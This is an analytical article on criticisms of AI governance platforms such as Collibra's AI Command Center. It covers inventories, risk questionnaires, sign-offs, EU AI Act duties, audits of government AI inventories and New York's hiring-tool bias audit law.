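# Criticisms of AI governance software such as Collibra's

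## What AI governance software does and what its critics say

Organizations use AI governance software to list their AI systems, assess them against laws and standards, record who approved them and store evidence of compliance. Critics argue that much of this work produces paperwork without making the systems less risky. Vendors and many practitioners answer that an organization cannot control a system it has not listed, and that newer products also test AI systems and block some of their actions.

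Collibra, one of the larger vendors, came to this market from data management. Its older product is a data catalog, a searchable index of the data an organization holds. The company moved from Brussels to New York in 2015 and says it has more than 700 customers, according to *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026). Collibra dated the beta documentation for its AI governance product 4 February 2024 (Collibra, 2024) and announced the launch shortly before a trade conference that March. The product has since become AI Command Center. Collibra describes the roles and assessment workflows of the old and new versions as nearly identical in *About AI Command Center*.

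Few published critics name Collibra. Most write about AI governance software or compliance work in general, and some of the research they rely on concerns other companies or government bodies. A finding about a city government's audit rules or a rival's questionnaire may suggest what to check in Collibra's product, but it doesn't establish that the product has the same problem.

### A CV-screening tool goes through the software

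Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and wants to govern it in Collibra.

Someone first has to register the tool. In Collibra's standard process, a business steward does this, a business-side employee responsible for a set of records. The steward enters only a name, a description, an owner and a domain, which is roughly the folder for the record. Collibra kept the form short because it considers this first step often the biggest hurdle for business users. The software can also fill in part of the inventory (the platform's list of AI systems) by connecting to services such as AWS Bedrock, Databricks and OpenAI and importing descriptions of the models there. An imported description is better evidence that a model exists than a typed one, but neither measures how the tool ranks applicants. A tool stays off the list if nobody registers it and no connection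 reaches it.

Four questionnaires, which Collibra calls assessments, then appear on the tool's page by default: Business Context, Data and AI Models, Legal and Ethics, and Risks and Safeguards. Weare, who was Collibra's deputy general counsel, describes in *AI governance as an enterprise business initiative* (2023) how the company handled this step for its own AI projects. A project's business sponsor collected the facts from the in-house analytics team or an outside vendor and answered the questions, and the legal team reviewed the answers. Weare admits that this is more work for the sponsor at the start, but argues that the reviewers then have everything in one place. When the tool is a CV screener bought from a vendor, many of the facts come from the company selling it.

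Collibra's *AI Governance* documentation lists the questions, which are sensible, and explains what happens to each answer. One question asks whether the use case will have human oversight or rely fully on automation. Another asks how the organization will monitor the model's accuracy and performance. Suppose the HR manager answers the second with "quarterly review with the vendor." Once a reviewer approves the questionnaire, the software copies that phrase into the Model Monitoring field on the tool's page, whether or not the quarterly reviews ever take place. Such an entry is an attestation, meaning a person's statement that something is true, entered without a measurement.

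Some questionnaire answers never appear on the tool's page. For example, the Legal and Ethics questionnaire asks whether the use case will make automated decisions about individuals, which is close to the central question for a tool that sorts job applicants. The answer stays in the questionnaire, so a later reader has to look for it there.

In the last item of Risks and Safeguards, the respondent rates the overall risk as high, medium or low. Collibra's *AI Governance product pages* state that the ratings "are not derived or calculated", so they simply record the respondent's choice. Collibra's guidance for choosing a rating defines a high risk as one that a single stakeholder can rarely describe and that usually needs an open-ended answer, and a low risk as one that is easy to describe and to automate. Because these definitions concern how hard a risk is to write down, they give the HR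 manager little help in judging how badly a faulty ranking could hurt an applicant. The charts in Collibra's *AI Command Center Business dashboard* draw on the same rating and on a second answer about how effective the safeguards are. The matrix of risks against safeguards therefore shows an executive two sets of opinions, which may be well informed.

This rating is separate from the tool's legal risk category, which Collibra covers in a different questionnaire, about the EU AI Act. IBM sells a comparable product, watsonx.governance, whose questionnaire helps a customer classify a use case as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. Under the Act, a CV-screening tool would ordinarily be high-risk, and Collibra's *AI and data compliance* gives AI in employment decisions as an example of that category. The same tool could still get a "medium" business rating, because the respondent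 picks that rating freely.

The classification leads to a list of duties, and products differ in how much of this step they automate. ServiceNow's *Assessment templates and risk assessment methodologies* describes rules that attach control objectives (statements of what a safeguard should achieve) to an AI system according to the answers given. Collibra's Legal and Ethics questionnaire leaves more to the respondent, who picks the relevant policies, standards and regulations from a list. The software then links each choice to the tool with the label "complies to." The label comes from Collibra's general data model and shouldn't be read as a verdict, but its wording implies compliance when the respondent has only said that the regulation is relevant. Collibra's purchase of trail ML, which Stan reported in October 2026, may change this step, since trail ML's software works out which rules apply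 and reruns its assessments when the underlying evidence changes.

When the owner of a questionnaire submits it for review, the business steward for that domain receives a task to approve or reject it. In Collibra's standard process, the same role also handles the tool's registration, although a large employer can assign different people. The employer can also add sign-offs, for example one from the legal department. The assignee completes a sign-off by ticking a box and typing a note, according to Collibra's *Working with sign-off activities*. An administrator can make a sign-off compulsory, so that the record cannot advance to its next stage without it. This restricts only the record, so the employer has to arrange separately to keep recruiters from switching on the tool before approval.

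Users add evidence by attaching files to a sign-off, which is where a measurement can first enter the record. If the employer or the vendor has tested whether the tool ranks equally qualified men and women the same, someone can upload the report. The software also accepts a sales brochure, so whoever opens the file has to tell the two apart.

Finally, an auditor asks to see the record. Collibra's *Manage an assessment* explains that a Print button turns a questionnaire into a PDF, which leaves out the descriptions and tooltips shown with the questions on screen. The auditor therefore reads the HR manager's answers without some of the guidance the manager had when writing them.

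So an employer can take the tool from registration to export without anyone running it on a single CV. Customers can improve on this default by writing their own questionnaires, requiring a test report before approval and refusing to deploy a tool whose record contains little information. Collibra calls assessments "currently the primary mechanism" for governing AI and expects more of the work to become automatic. AI Command Center already collects monitoring results from some deployed AI agents (AI systems that take actions in other software).

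### Why companies buy it

Regulation is the main selling point. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring. *Implementation of an AI governance scheme*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, sets out these duties, which include a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic recording of events while the system runs, and human oversight. A governance platform can hold the technical documentation, but it can hold only a description or a sample of the logging and human oversight. The logs have to come from the CV-screening tool as it runs, and oversight depends on recruiters who have the time and authority to overrule a ranking.

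Most of the heavy duties also fall on the provider, the company that develops the tool and puts it on the market. An employer that buys the tool is usually a deployer, and Taylor Wessing describes the deployer's obligations as less intensive: staff training, human oversight, data governance and transparency. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover an exemption from the high-risk class that providers claim through self-assessment, but it does not apply to systems that profile people. A tool that scores individual applicants would probably count as profiling and so remain high-risk.

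The employer has more time than it expected to meet the high-risk rules for hiring tools, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July. The legislators said late technical standards and late national oversight arrangements had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses whose deadline moved to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, an employer filling in the EU questionnaire is preparing for duties that start in a year.

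Stan gives a less flattering explanation for the demand, arguing that automated compliance sells because "the duty is heavy and the checking is thin." The argument has some merit, but Stan's evidence is a European enforcement unit with 36 staff that supervises frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. We can infer little from its size about how closely national authorities will inspect hiring tools once the rules apply.

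Nearly every vendor's list of templates also includes the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001. The framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and is voluntary. It sorts the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Measure function calls for actual measurement of an AI system's risks. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, and a company can hire an outside body to certify that it conforms. The certificate covers the company's management system, not whether a particular CV-screening tool ranks people fairly, though a customer who sees the certificate in a sales presentation might not know that.

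The research firm Gartner expects these pressures to increase spending on AI governance platforms from $492 million in 2026 to more than $1 billion by 2030 (*Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*, 2026). It published the forecast in February, five months before the EU changed the law. Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%, which is a reason to buy the software even if it prevents no harm. Gartner's *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* lists 54 products. Gartner's definition of a governance platform covers more than record-keeping. A product must offer an inventory, approvals with attestation, and evidence collection, and it must also enforce policies while AI systems run.

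### What the critics are charging

Compliance theater, a pejorative term often used loosely in this debate, is activity that shows compliance to an audience without changing the risk. People can do it sincerely. For example, an HR manager may answer every question about a hiring tool honestly, a lawyer may read every answer, and both may believe that applicants are now better protected, although nobody has tested the tool or changed how recruiters use it.

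Governance-washing means using governance activity to claim more responsibility than an organization's practice supports. An employer does this if it tells applicants that its hiring AI has "passed a rigorous fairness review" when the review consisted of the questionnaires above. Compliance theater doesn't require a misleading public claim, since an employer can stage it only for its own auditors. An employer whose controls do reduce risk can still be governance-washing if it exaggerates them in public. Critics can show governance-washing by comparing the public claim with the practice, but to establish compliance theater they have to show that the risk did not change.

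Both terms cover three separate charges, which critics often run together. One is that the records are incomplete. The employer registered the CV-screening tool, but a regional office uses a chatbot to summarize interviews and never told anyone. Another is that nobody checks the records. According to the CV-screening tool's entry, a recruiter reviews every rejection, but no one has checked whether this happens. The most damaging charge is that even a complete and accurate record doesn't make the system safer. The employer could record everything about the tool accurately, upload a test showing that it marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and keep using it unchanged.

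The charges need different evidence and have different remedies. A survey showing that companies have lost track of half their AI systems supports the charge of incompleteness, but it cannot show whether a full list would have prevented any harm. Automatic discovery of AI systems might complete the list without correcting false answers. Audits and tests can expose false answers, but applicants benefit only if someone then changes the tool or stops using it. A record can lead to this, because a reviewer who reads that the tool rejects people with no human involved can refuse to approve it. The number of questions on the form matters less to the dispute than how often reviewers refuse and whether their refusals hold when a business unit badly wants the tool.

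Vendors generally reply as Collibra does on its *AI Command Center* sales page: "You can't command what you can't count." That is a fair answer to critics who think an inventory is worthless, but it doesn't address the criticism that companies count their AI systems but don't change them.

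## The inventory of AI systems: what it records and what it misses

A person can add an AI system to a governance platform's inventory by declaring it, as the business steward did for the CV-screening tool, or the system can be imported through a connection to a platform where engineers build or run models. Collibra can also connect to Azure AI Foundry, MLflow and AWS SageMaker. The import describes the model, but somebody still has to record what the company uses it for, which staff can do by linking the model to a use case, Collibra's term for the business purpose a model serves.

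Entries for AI agents contain more information. Collibra's *Govern every AI agent across its full lifecycle* describes a record that names the agent's owner and links the agent to its use case, underlying model, permitted tools, data, versions and deployments. Collibra's example is a customer-service agent that calls one model and three approved tools and hands some work to a second agent. Someone planning to change the second agent can see from the record that the first depends on it. An entry can also include monitoring results and a trust score.

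Because Collibra has a background in data management, its inventory also includes lineage, a map of how data moves through a company's systems. The software builds these maps by reading database queries and business reports, according to VentureBeat. For AI, lineage links each model to the datasets that feed it. If the employer discovers that a table of past hires contains wrong job grades, it can look up which of its models learned from that table. This is probably the best reason to keep an inventory in Collibra rather than in a spreadsheet. But lineage covers only the company's own data systems. The vendor may have trained the CV-screening tool on data the employer never held, and when a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot, there is no database query for the software to read.

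### How systems go missing

Undeclared AI use, often called "shadow AI," is hard to measure. The consulting firm EY polled technology executives, and its *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. This is a rough guess, because executives can't reliably count projects they haven't been told about. A later EY survey asked 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies about their own capabilities, which they should know better. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% had a formal AI policy, while 26% said they could not detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. Among the 91% whose companies were piloting or deploying AI agents, 47% admitted that the company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment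 deadline.

Collibra also has survey figures, and its marketing overstates what they show. In September 2025 the Harris Poll questioned 304 US decision-makers in data, privacy and AI for Collibra. It found that 91% worked at organizations developing or rolling out AI agents, and 48% at organizations establishing formal AI governance policies. When it launched AI Command Center, Collibra cited this gap as the cause of "agents acting in production without clear ownership." If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least 43% of respondents worked at organizations that were pursuing agents without establishing such policies, a fair reason for concern. But most of the organizations were at an early stage with agents, and the published results don't include the number of agents without an owner. A company can know who owns every agent without having a formal policy, and EY's figures suggest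 that many companies with a policy lack that knowledge.

Auditors of public bodies have produced better evidence, because they can look for AI systems themselves and compare what they find with the inventory. Their audits cover government agencies that compiled inventories largely by asking their own staff. These audits do not examine Collibra's software or its customers.

The most detailed account is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The IRS's inventory held 126 active AI use cases in June 2025. It left out several AI tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. It also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, until GAO pointed out the omission. The officials responsible for missing entries knew that the IRS had an AI governance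 process, but told GAO they hadn't realized it covered AI from contractors.

In ID.me's case, officials did not know that the service used AI. A better form would not have helped, because officials cannot declare a feature they don't know about, and a vendor can add one to software that the customer approved years earlier. Searching contracts helps only partly because, as IRS procurement staff pointed out, contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has committed to rechecking previously authorized systems to see whether AI has been added, in response to its Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026).

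Entries also arrive late and go out of date. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to spot possible insider threats among users of its computers, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Another entry described a model the agency had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units had since adopted the model to choose returns for audits aimed at noncompliance, but all three uses shared one entry. GAO wanted separate entries because a new setting can bring new risks. The IRS disagreed, arguing that the uses had a similar goal.

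GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no status or stage of development. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts, and officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That is sensible for a short-staffed team, but a reviewer can assess little from an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit.

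Automatic connections would not have closed all of these gaps. A connection to AWS Bedrock covers the company's models in Bedrock, but not AI on a contractor's own servers or a chatbot that an employee opens in a browser. SiliconANGLE's *Collibra's new AI Command Center promises to combat agentic hallucinations* (2026) calls integration the biggest challenge for the product, since large companies use many models, databases and agent frameworks from different suppliers. The article warns that Collibra may end up with "just another dashboard that developers ignore" if it can't connect to them.

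### New York City still has no complete list

New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of AI governance in New York City agencies in 2023. The agencies had to report certain uses of AI each year, but had no rules or guidance on how to use it. DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partly implemented each of the three earlier recommendations, and as of April its agencies were still not reporting clearly on the AI they used. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports DiNapoli's complaint that the city has no full list of the AI its agencies use. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary.

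A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report on algorithmic tools, published in March, listed a record number. The increase may well reflect better reporting, but it may also reflect more use of AI. A rising count can't show how many tools are still missing from the report.

New York State has had similar trouble. Only 13 of its roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could "directly impact the public" in the state's first inventory, and several high-profile programs were missing, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Ambiguous instructions may explain some of the shortfall. The follow-up on the city noted continuing disagreement there about what counts as AI, and the definition that federal agencies work with has changed. Federal guidance required them to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

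Older federal inventories had many of the same faults. GAO reviewed the inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies. Two inventories listed uses that turned out not to be AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure GAO warns*.

### How a dashboard can read 95% when the true figure is 57%

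Suppose a firm runs 200 AI systems and has listed 120 of them. Its dashboard shows that it has assessed 95% of its systems. The software calculates this from the listed systems, so the firm has assessed 114, or 57% of what it runs. The dashboard shows only 6 of the 86 unassessed systems, because the other 80 are not listed.

Now suppose the firm searches properly and finds 40 more systems, none of them assessed.

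| | Systems listed | Systems assessed | Dashboard figure | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 120 | 114 | 95% | 57% |
| After the search | 160 | 114 | 71% | 57% |

The dashboard figure has dropped by 24 points, even though the firm knows more about its systems and none of them has become riskier. A manager whose performance review depends on that figure therefore has a reason not to look for unrecorded systems.

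These numbers are invented, and a real firm could not calculate the last column, because it would not know about the 200. USDA inspectors, for example, could not verify that the department's list of 82 AI use cases was complete, because it rested solely on self-reporting, which they warned can create "a false sense of security." A firm can compare its inventory with records that don't depend on the same people, such as invoices or login data. If it picks 50 AI products at random from its invoices and finds only 30 in the inventory, it has good reason to distrust the 95%. This check still misses free tools, which generate no invoice.

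### Telemetry as a replacement for declarations

Some researchers would stop relying on declarations altogether. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, argue that inventories based on what people report are always incomplete and stale, because developers can add a new model over a weekend and governance teams work much more slowly. They propose using telemetry, meaning data that running systems send automatically about what they do. Many engineering teams already log calls to language models in services such as LangSmith and Datadog, so that they can find faults and control costs. Each log record shows which model ran, which program called it, whether the program looked up documents first and what the call cost. In the proposed design, an AI agent scans these logs continuously and registers any system that the inventory lacks. Other automated checks log in briefly with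 read-only access and confirm that the required settings are in place. (One of the authors gives a contact address at what appears to be a compliance-software business.)

The proposal would make inventories more current. Bandara and colleagues also consider the logs more complete than any registry kept by hand, but this can be true only of systems that send logs to a service the scanner can read. An employee's personal chatbot account would not have appeared in the IRS's logs, and neither would ID.me's identity checks if they ran on the contractor's servers.

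The larger difficulty is that the records may not show what a system is used for. A program that scores CVs and one that scores customer complaints can leave almost identical records, in which the same model takes in a document and returns a number. Under the EU AI Act, the first would ordinarily be high-risk and the second probably would not, because the legal category depends heavily on how the organization uses the system. The text sent to the model would often settle the question, but the proposed design does not collect it, in order to protect confidential data. A program name such as "cv-ranker" would be a strong hint, although it is also a developer's declaration.

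After discovery software finds a system, a person still has to say what it is for. Telemetry can help check the answer. If the owner describes a tool as a small pilot but the logs record 40,000 calls a month, a reviewer can ask about the discrepancy.

### Why practitioners keep lists anyway

A company can't test, fix or switch off an AI system it doesn't know about. If a supplier announces that one version of its model leaks personal data, a company with a decent inventory can find the affected tools and call their owners the same afternoon. Without an inventory, it has to start by writing to every department and hoping for replies. Even an incomplete list helps, and the firm in the example, with 120 of its 200 systems listed, could deal with most of the problem quickly.

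Practitioners can also point to bank supervisors, who have long expected banks to keep inventories of the models they use for lending, trading and other decisions. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists the inventory among the core pillars of the supervisors' guidance, alongside validation and monitoring. Supervisors expect an inventory partly because models can fail together. If five models rely on the same faulty data, a reviewer who looks at one at a time may never notice the shared problem.

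However, the current US guidance is a weaker precedent than the guidance it replaced. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators, superseded the 2011 guidance. It describes a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice" and states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems that Collibra now promotes its inventory for. According to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*, the regulators have promised to ask for comments on how banks should manage these systems.

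Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank that has listed its models should also judge each one's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. The bank should test the important models more rigorously and have them reviewed by independent experts with enough standing to force a change. An inventory helps those experts find the models they need to review, but an entry alone is not evidence that a model works.

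USDA's inspectors compared the 82 entries on the department's unverified list of AI systems with its security records and found that 73 of the systems had gone into operation without the formal authorization that USDA's rules require. The list helped the inspectors identify these systems, but listing them had not prevented them from running without authorization.

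## Questionnaires, approvals and documents for auditors

After someone lists an AI system in a governance platform, the system goes through a questionnaire, a risk rating, approvals and the preparation of a file for auditors. People make judgments at each step, including those that look automatic.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of an automated tool used in hiring or promotion, but only if it counts as an "automated employment decision tool." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts if the employer relies exclusively on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. A platform could turn this test into three tick boxes and apply it without error. An HR manager who thinks recruiters treat a CV-screening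 tool's ranking as one factor among several would tick none of them, so the law would seem not to apply and nobody would order the audit. A colleague who has watched recruiters work down the list from the top might tick the second box. To find out who is right, someone would have to count how often recruiters pass over the top-ranked applicants.

Turning a measurement into a grade also takes judgment. The audit firm Eticas has published its full grading method for one risk, the leaking of personal data. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) applies the method to published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The model never revealed an email address from its context when asked plainly. It revealed an address in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% after seeing three. Eticas converts these rates into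 severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst severity sets the grade, which is E on a scale from A to E. Using the average rate, 45%, would have hidden how easily the protection fails.

Eticas chose a 60% leak rate as the start of its top severity level. It chose 30% for data the model memorized in training, because the people affected don't know they are exposed. Another auditor could defend different numbers, and Eticas calls these a first attempt and keeps most of its other thresholds private. But outsiders can see these two thresholds and dispute them, which they can't do when a respondent simply picks "medium."

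The EU AI Act leaves similar choices open. It requires "appropriate levels" of robustness and an examination of data for "possible biases." In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) point out that any pass-or-fail check of these duties needs a number that the law doesn't supply. They propose recording every threshold next to the result, with the reason for choosing it. If a questionnaire asks only whether the system is robust enough, the answer doesn't show what threshold the respondent used.

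### Approvals can spread responsibility

Suppose the CV-screening tool needs sign-offs from legal, security, data protection and HR. The lawyer assumes somebody technical has looked at the rankings. The security reviewer has checked the logins, the data protection officer has checked how long the employer keeps the CVs, and HR trusts the vendor. The record shows four approvals, although nobody has examined whether the tool ranks people sensibly, and each approver can blame the other three if it turns out to be unfair.

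Committees had this problem long before governance software, which mainly makes the signatures easier to collect. Written approvals also help establish who was responsible. When the record names a person and a date, an investigator can ask that person what they looked at, which is harder if the tool went live after an informal conversation. An investigator learns almost nothing from a note that reads "Approved", but can see what the approver knew and chose to accept from one that reads "read the vendor's bias test of 3 March, no results for applicants over 50". A company can require this detail in every note and make one person answerable for the whole decision.

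### The theory behind the criticism

The idea of compliance theater owes much to three scholars who studied other kinds of compliance. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't inspect an organization's work directly, so they inspect its system for controlling the work. Organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit. By this argument, a hospital could pass an audit of its complaints procedure without improving its care.

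Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The statutes banned discrimination but largely left employers to work out what compliance involved. Employers wrote policies and set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Ari Waldman, a law professor, later applied her argument to privacy law and the vendors of privacy-compliance software. To build a product, a vendor has to decide what a vague rule requires, and its customers may adopt that interpretation without realizing that anyone made a choice.

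The combined argument is that the law is vague, so companies or their vendors decide what counts as compliance. They prefer versions that are easy to document, and outsiders check the documents, so the underlying practice can stay the same.

The premise about vague law also applies readily to AI, as the phrase "appropriate levels" of robustness shows. Waldman's point about vendors applies less to Collibra's standard questionnaire, which leaves much of the interpreting to the customer, than it would to software that works out the duties by itself.

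Power's premise applies less well to AI systems. An auditor can't rerun a year of hospital care, but can put a thousand CVs through a ranking tool, change only the names, run them again and compare the results. Auditors who read only documents about an AI system usually do so to save money or because they lack access to the system, and a regulator or a customer could insist on more. It's too early to know whether European authorities will behave like Edelman's judges and accept a well-kept file as proof of compliance, because the high-risk rules for hiring tools don't apply yet.

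### What developers do with the forms

The best evidence on whether this paperwork changes practice comes from watching people at work. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed one technology organization between April and November 2023. They sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, about 22 hours in total, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had written templates, broken the work into steps and coached the developers, but the developers largely ignored the assessment templates. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template and filled in only the section on data sources, which she needed for her own task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

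That last case is about as close to compliance theater as field research gets, but it involved only one team in one organization, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings. They were studying templates and coaching, not a commercial platform. One developer told them she would use the templates only if somebody made her. A platform with compulsory sign-offs can make people fill in forms, but they may put little thought into them.

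To improve the form, the same researchers built a version of Microsoft's assessment guide that showed users short, surprising stories about harm their own system might cause, and tested it on 29 practitioners. Those who saw these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm. Nahar and colleagues didn't test whether anyone later changed a system, but the result suggests that some of the indifference comes from dull questions, which a vendor could fix.

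In a smaller study, developers judged the legal duties themselves. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) ran a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 with eight staff of an AI startup: three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. The group discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act and agreed where to place each on a chart of effort against impact. They placed technical documentation, risk management and data governance in the high-effort, low-impact corner, labeled "Money Pit." They rated logging much more favorably, because the developers already wanted a record of what their AI did. Customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, and the tool that logged errors also served for compliance.

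The startup already held an ISO 42001 certificate for its management of AI, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that this hadn't made the developers aware of what the law requires of each product, which slightly supports Power's worry. The study has limits, however. Jarvers was the company's own AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite, and none of the company's products was high-risk under the Act. Data governance scored badly partly because the team doesn't train its own models and couldn't tell what the rule required of it.

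More importantly, the developers rated the paperwork's value to themselves and their users. Technical documentation mainly serves outsiders who have no reason to take a company's word. A rejected applicant's lawyer, for example, might value the same document highly. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos themselves write that "external oversight of self-interested organizations requires evidence."

Neither study can show how common these attitudes are. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Some of its findings favor the vendors. Before 2023, documentation was often missing or left to volunteers. Since then it has become more standardized, often with designated staff, and a few companies consider its quality in performance reviews. Regulation, including rules not yet in force,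 helps staff get funding for the work.

On the other hand, more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues write that documentation often becomes a compliance task when time or staff is short. In a few studies of regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources, organizations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. The same problem could arise in a governance platform if an employer adds a compulsory field for a fairness test that nobody on staff knows how to run.

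Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft both sells AI and publishes an assessment template. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Practitioners can report that a form felt like box-ticking, but their impressions can't show whether the form made the people affected by the AI system any safer.

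### An accurate document can go out of date

Even a conscientious team's documentation can become misleading. Paul and Nandy give the hypothetical example of a model card, a short standard description of a model, that still reports a 3% rate of made-up answers after the rate in daily use has climbed to 9%. If the system gave 10,000 answers a month, users would get 900 made-up answers instead of the 300 implied by the card.

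An assessment can become inaccurate without anyone lying. Paul and Nandy describe a scenario in which a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness passes its assessment. Three weeks later, engineers update the collection of documents it searches, and its error rate more than doubles. The model hasn't changed, so the update may not count as the "substantial modification" that triggers a new assessment under the EU AI Act. Continuous reassessment is meant to catch such changes.

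The outdated card still has some value. Without the 3% on file, an engineer who measured 9% would not know that the system had become worse. A careful reader can also allow for the card's age if it gives the date, version and test behind the number. A dashboard that shows only a green tick is more dangerous, because the reader cannot tell that the tick is based on an old measurement.

### Who checks the documents

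Local Law 144 has produced the best evidence on this question, because it makes employers publish some of their paperwork. An employer must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

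This is a good answer to critics who think compliance work never involves testing. Many employers would never have calculated such a ratio if the law hadn't required it, and a platform that withholds approval until someone uploads the audit could have the same effect. But the law doesn't require employers to reach a particular ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although it might then face a discrimination claim.

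The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to DLA Piper, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

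Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. These rules cover paperwork and auditing, so the potential violations don't show that 17 employers discriminated against anyone. They do illustrate how much the result of a document review depends on the reviewer. The city's staff had a formal workbook for these reviews and access to technical experts in another city office, but used neither.

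Complaints didn't make up for the weak reviews. When state auditors posed as members of the public and called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain or to investigate all of the potential violations, though it may look into some.

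The 32 companies were probably among the more diligent, since researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had found that they published their audits. Many other employers had published nothing. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, which describes earlier research on the law, notes that no mechanism existed to verify what employers disclosed. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, is named for a related problem. The law's coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output, so an outsider who finds no bias audit on the employer's website can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it didn't apply.

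This evidence suggests that files are more useful when more people can read them, although none of it concerns Collibra or any other governance platform. State auditors could catch what the city missed because the bias audits were public. The file in an employer's governance platform is normally private, so if the company's own reviewers miss something, there may be nobody else to catch it until a regulator or a court asks for the file.

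An auditor has to reach conclusions independently. In 2026 an anonymous source alleged that Delve, a startup selling security-compliance software, had prepared auditors' conclusions in advance. Delve denied this, and its business is different from Collibra's. But any software that assembles a file for an auditor could also draft the auditor's findings, so a customer relying on a certificate should ask who wrote the conclusions and what that person examined.

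### Heavy duties and rare checks

Stan attributes the demand to heavy duties and thin checking. A company in that position gains most from a product that makes its file look complete at low cost. For example, penalties under Local Law 144 run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper, so one violation left in place for a year could cost $547,500. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a tool properly and fixing the problems found costs $50,000 a year, while passable paperwork costs $5,000. An employer that cares only about the fine saves money with the paperwork as long as its yearly chance of getting caught is below about 8%. Given the enforcement the Comptroller described, many employers could reasonably have guessed that their chance was lower than that.

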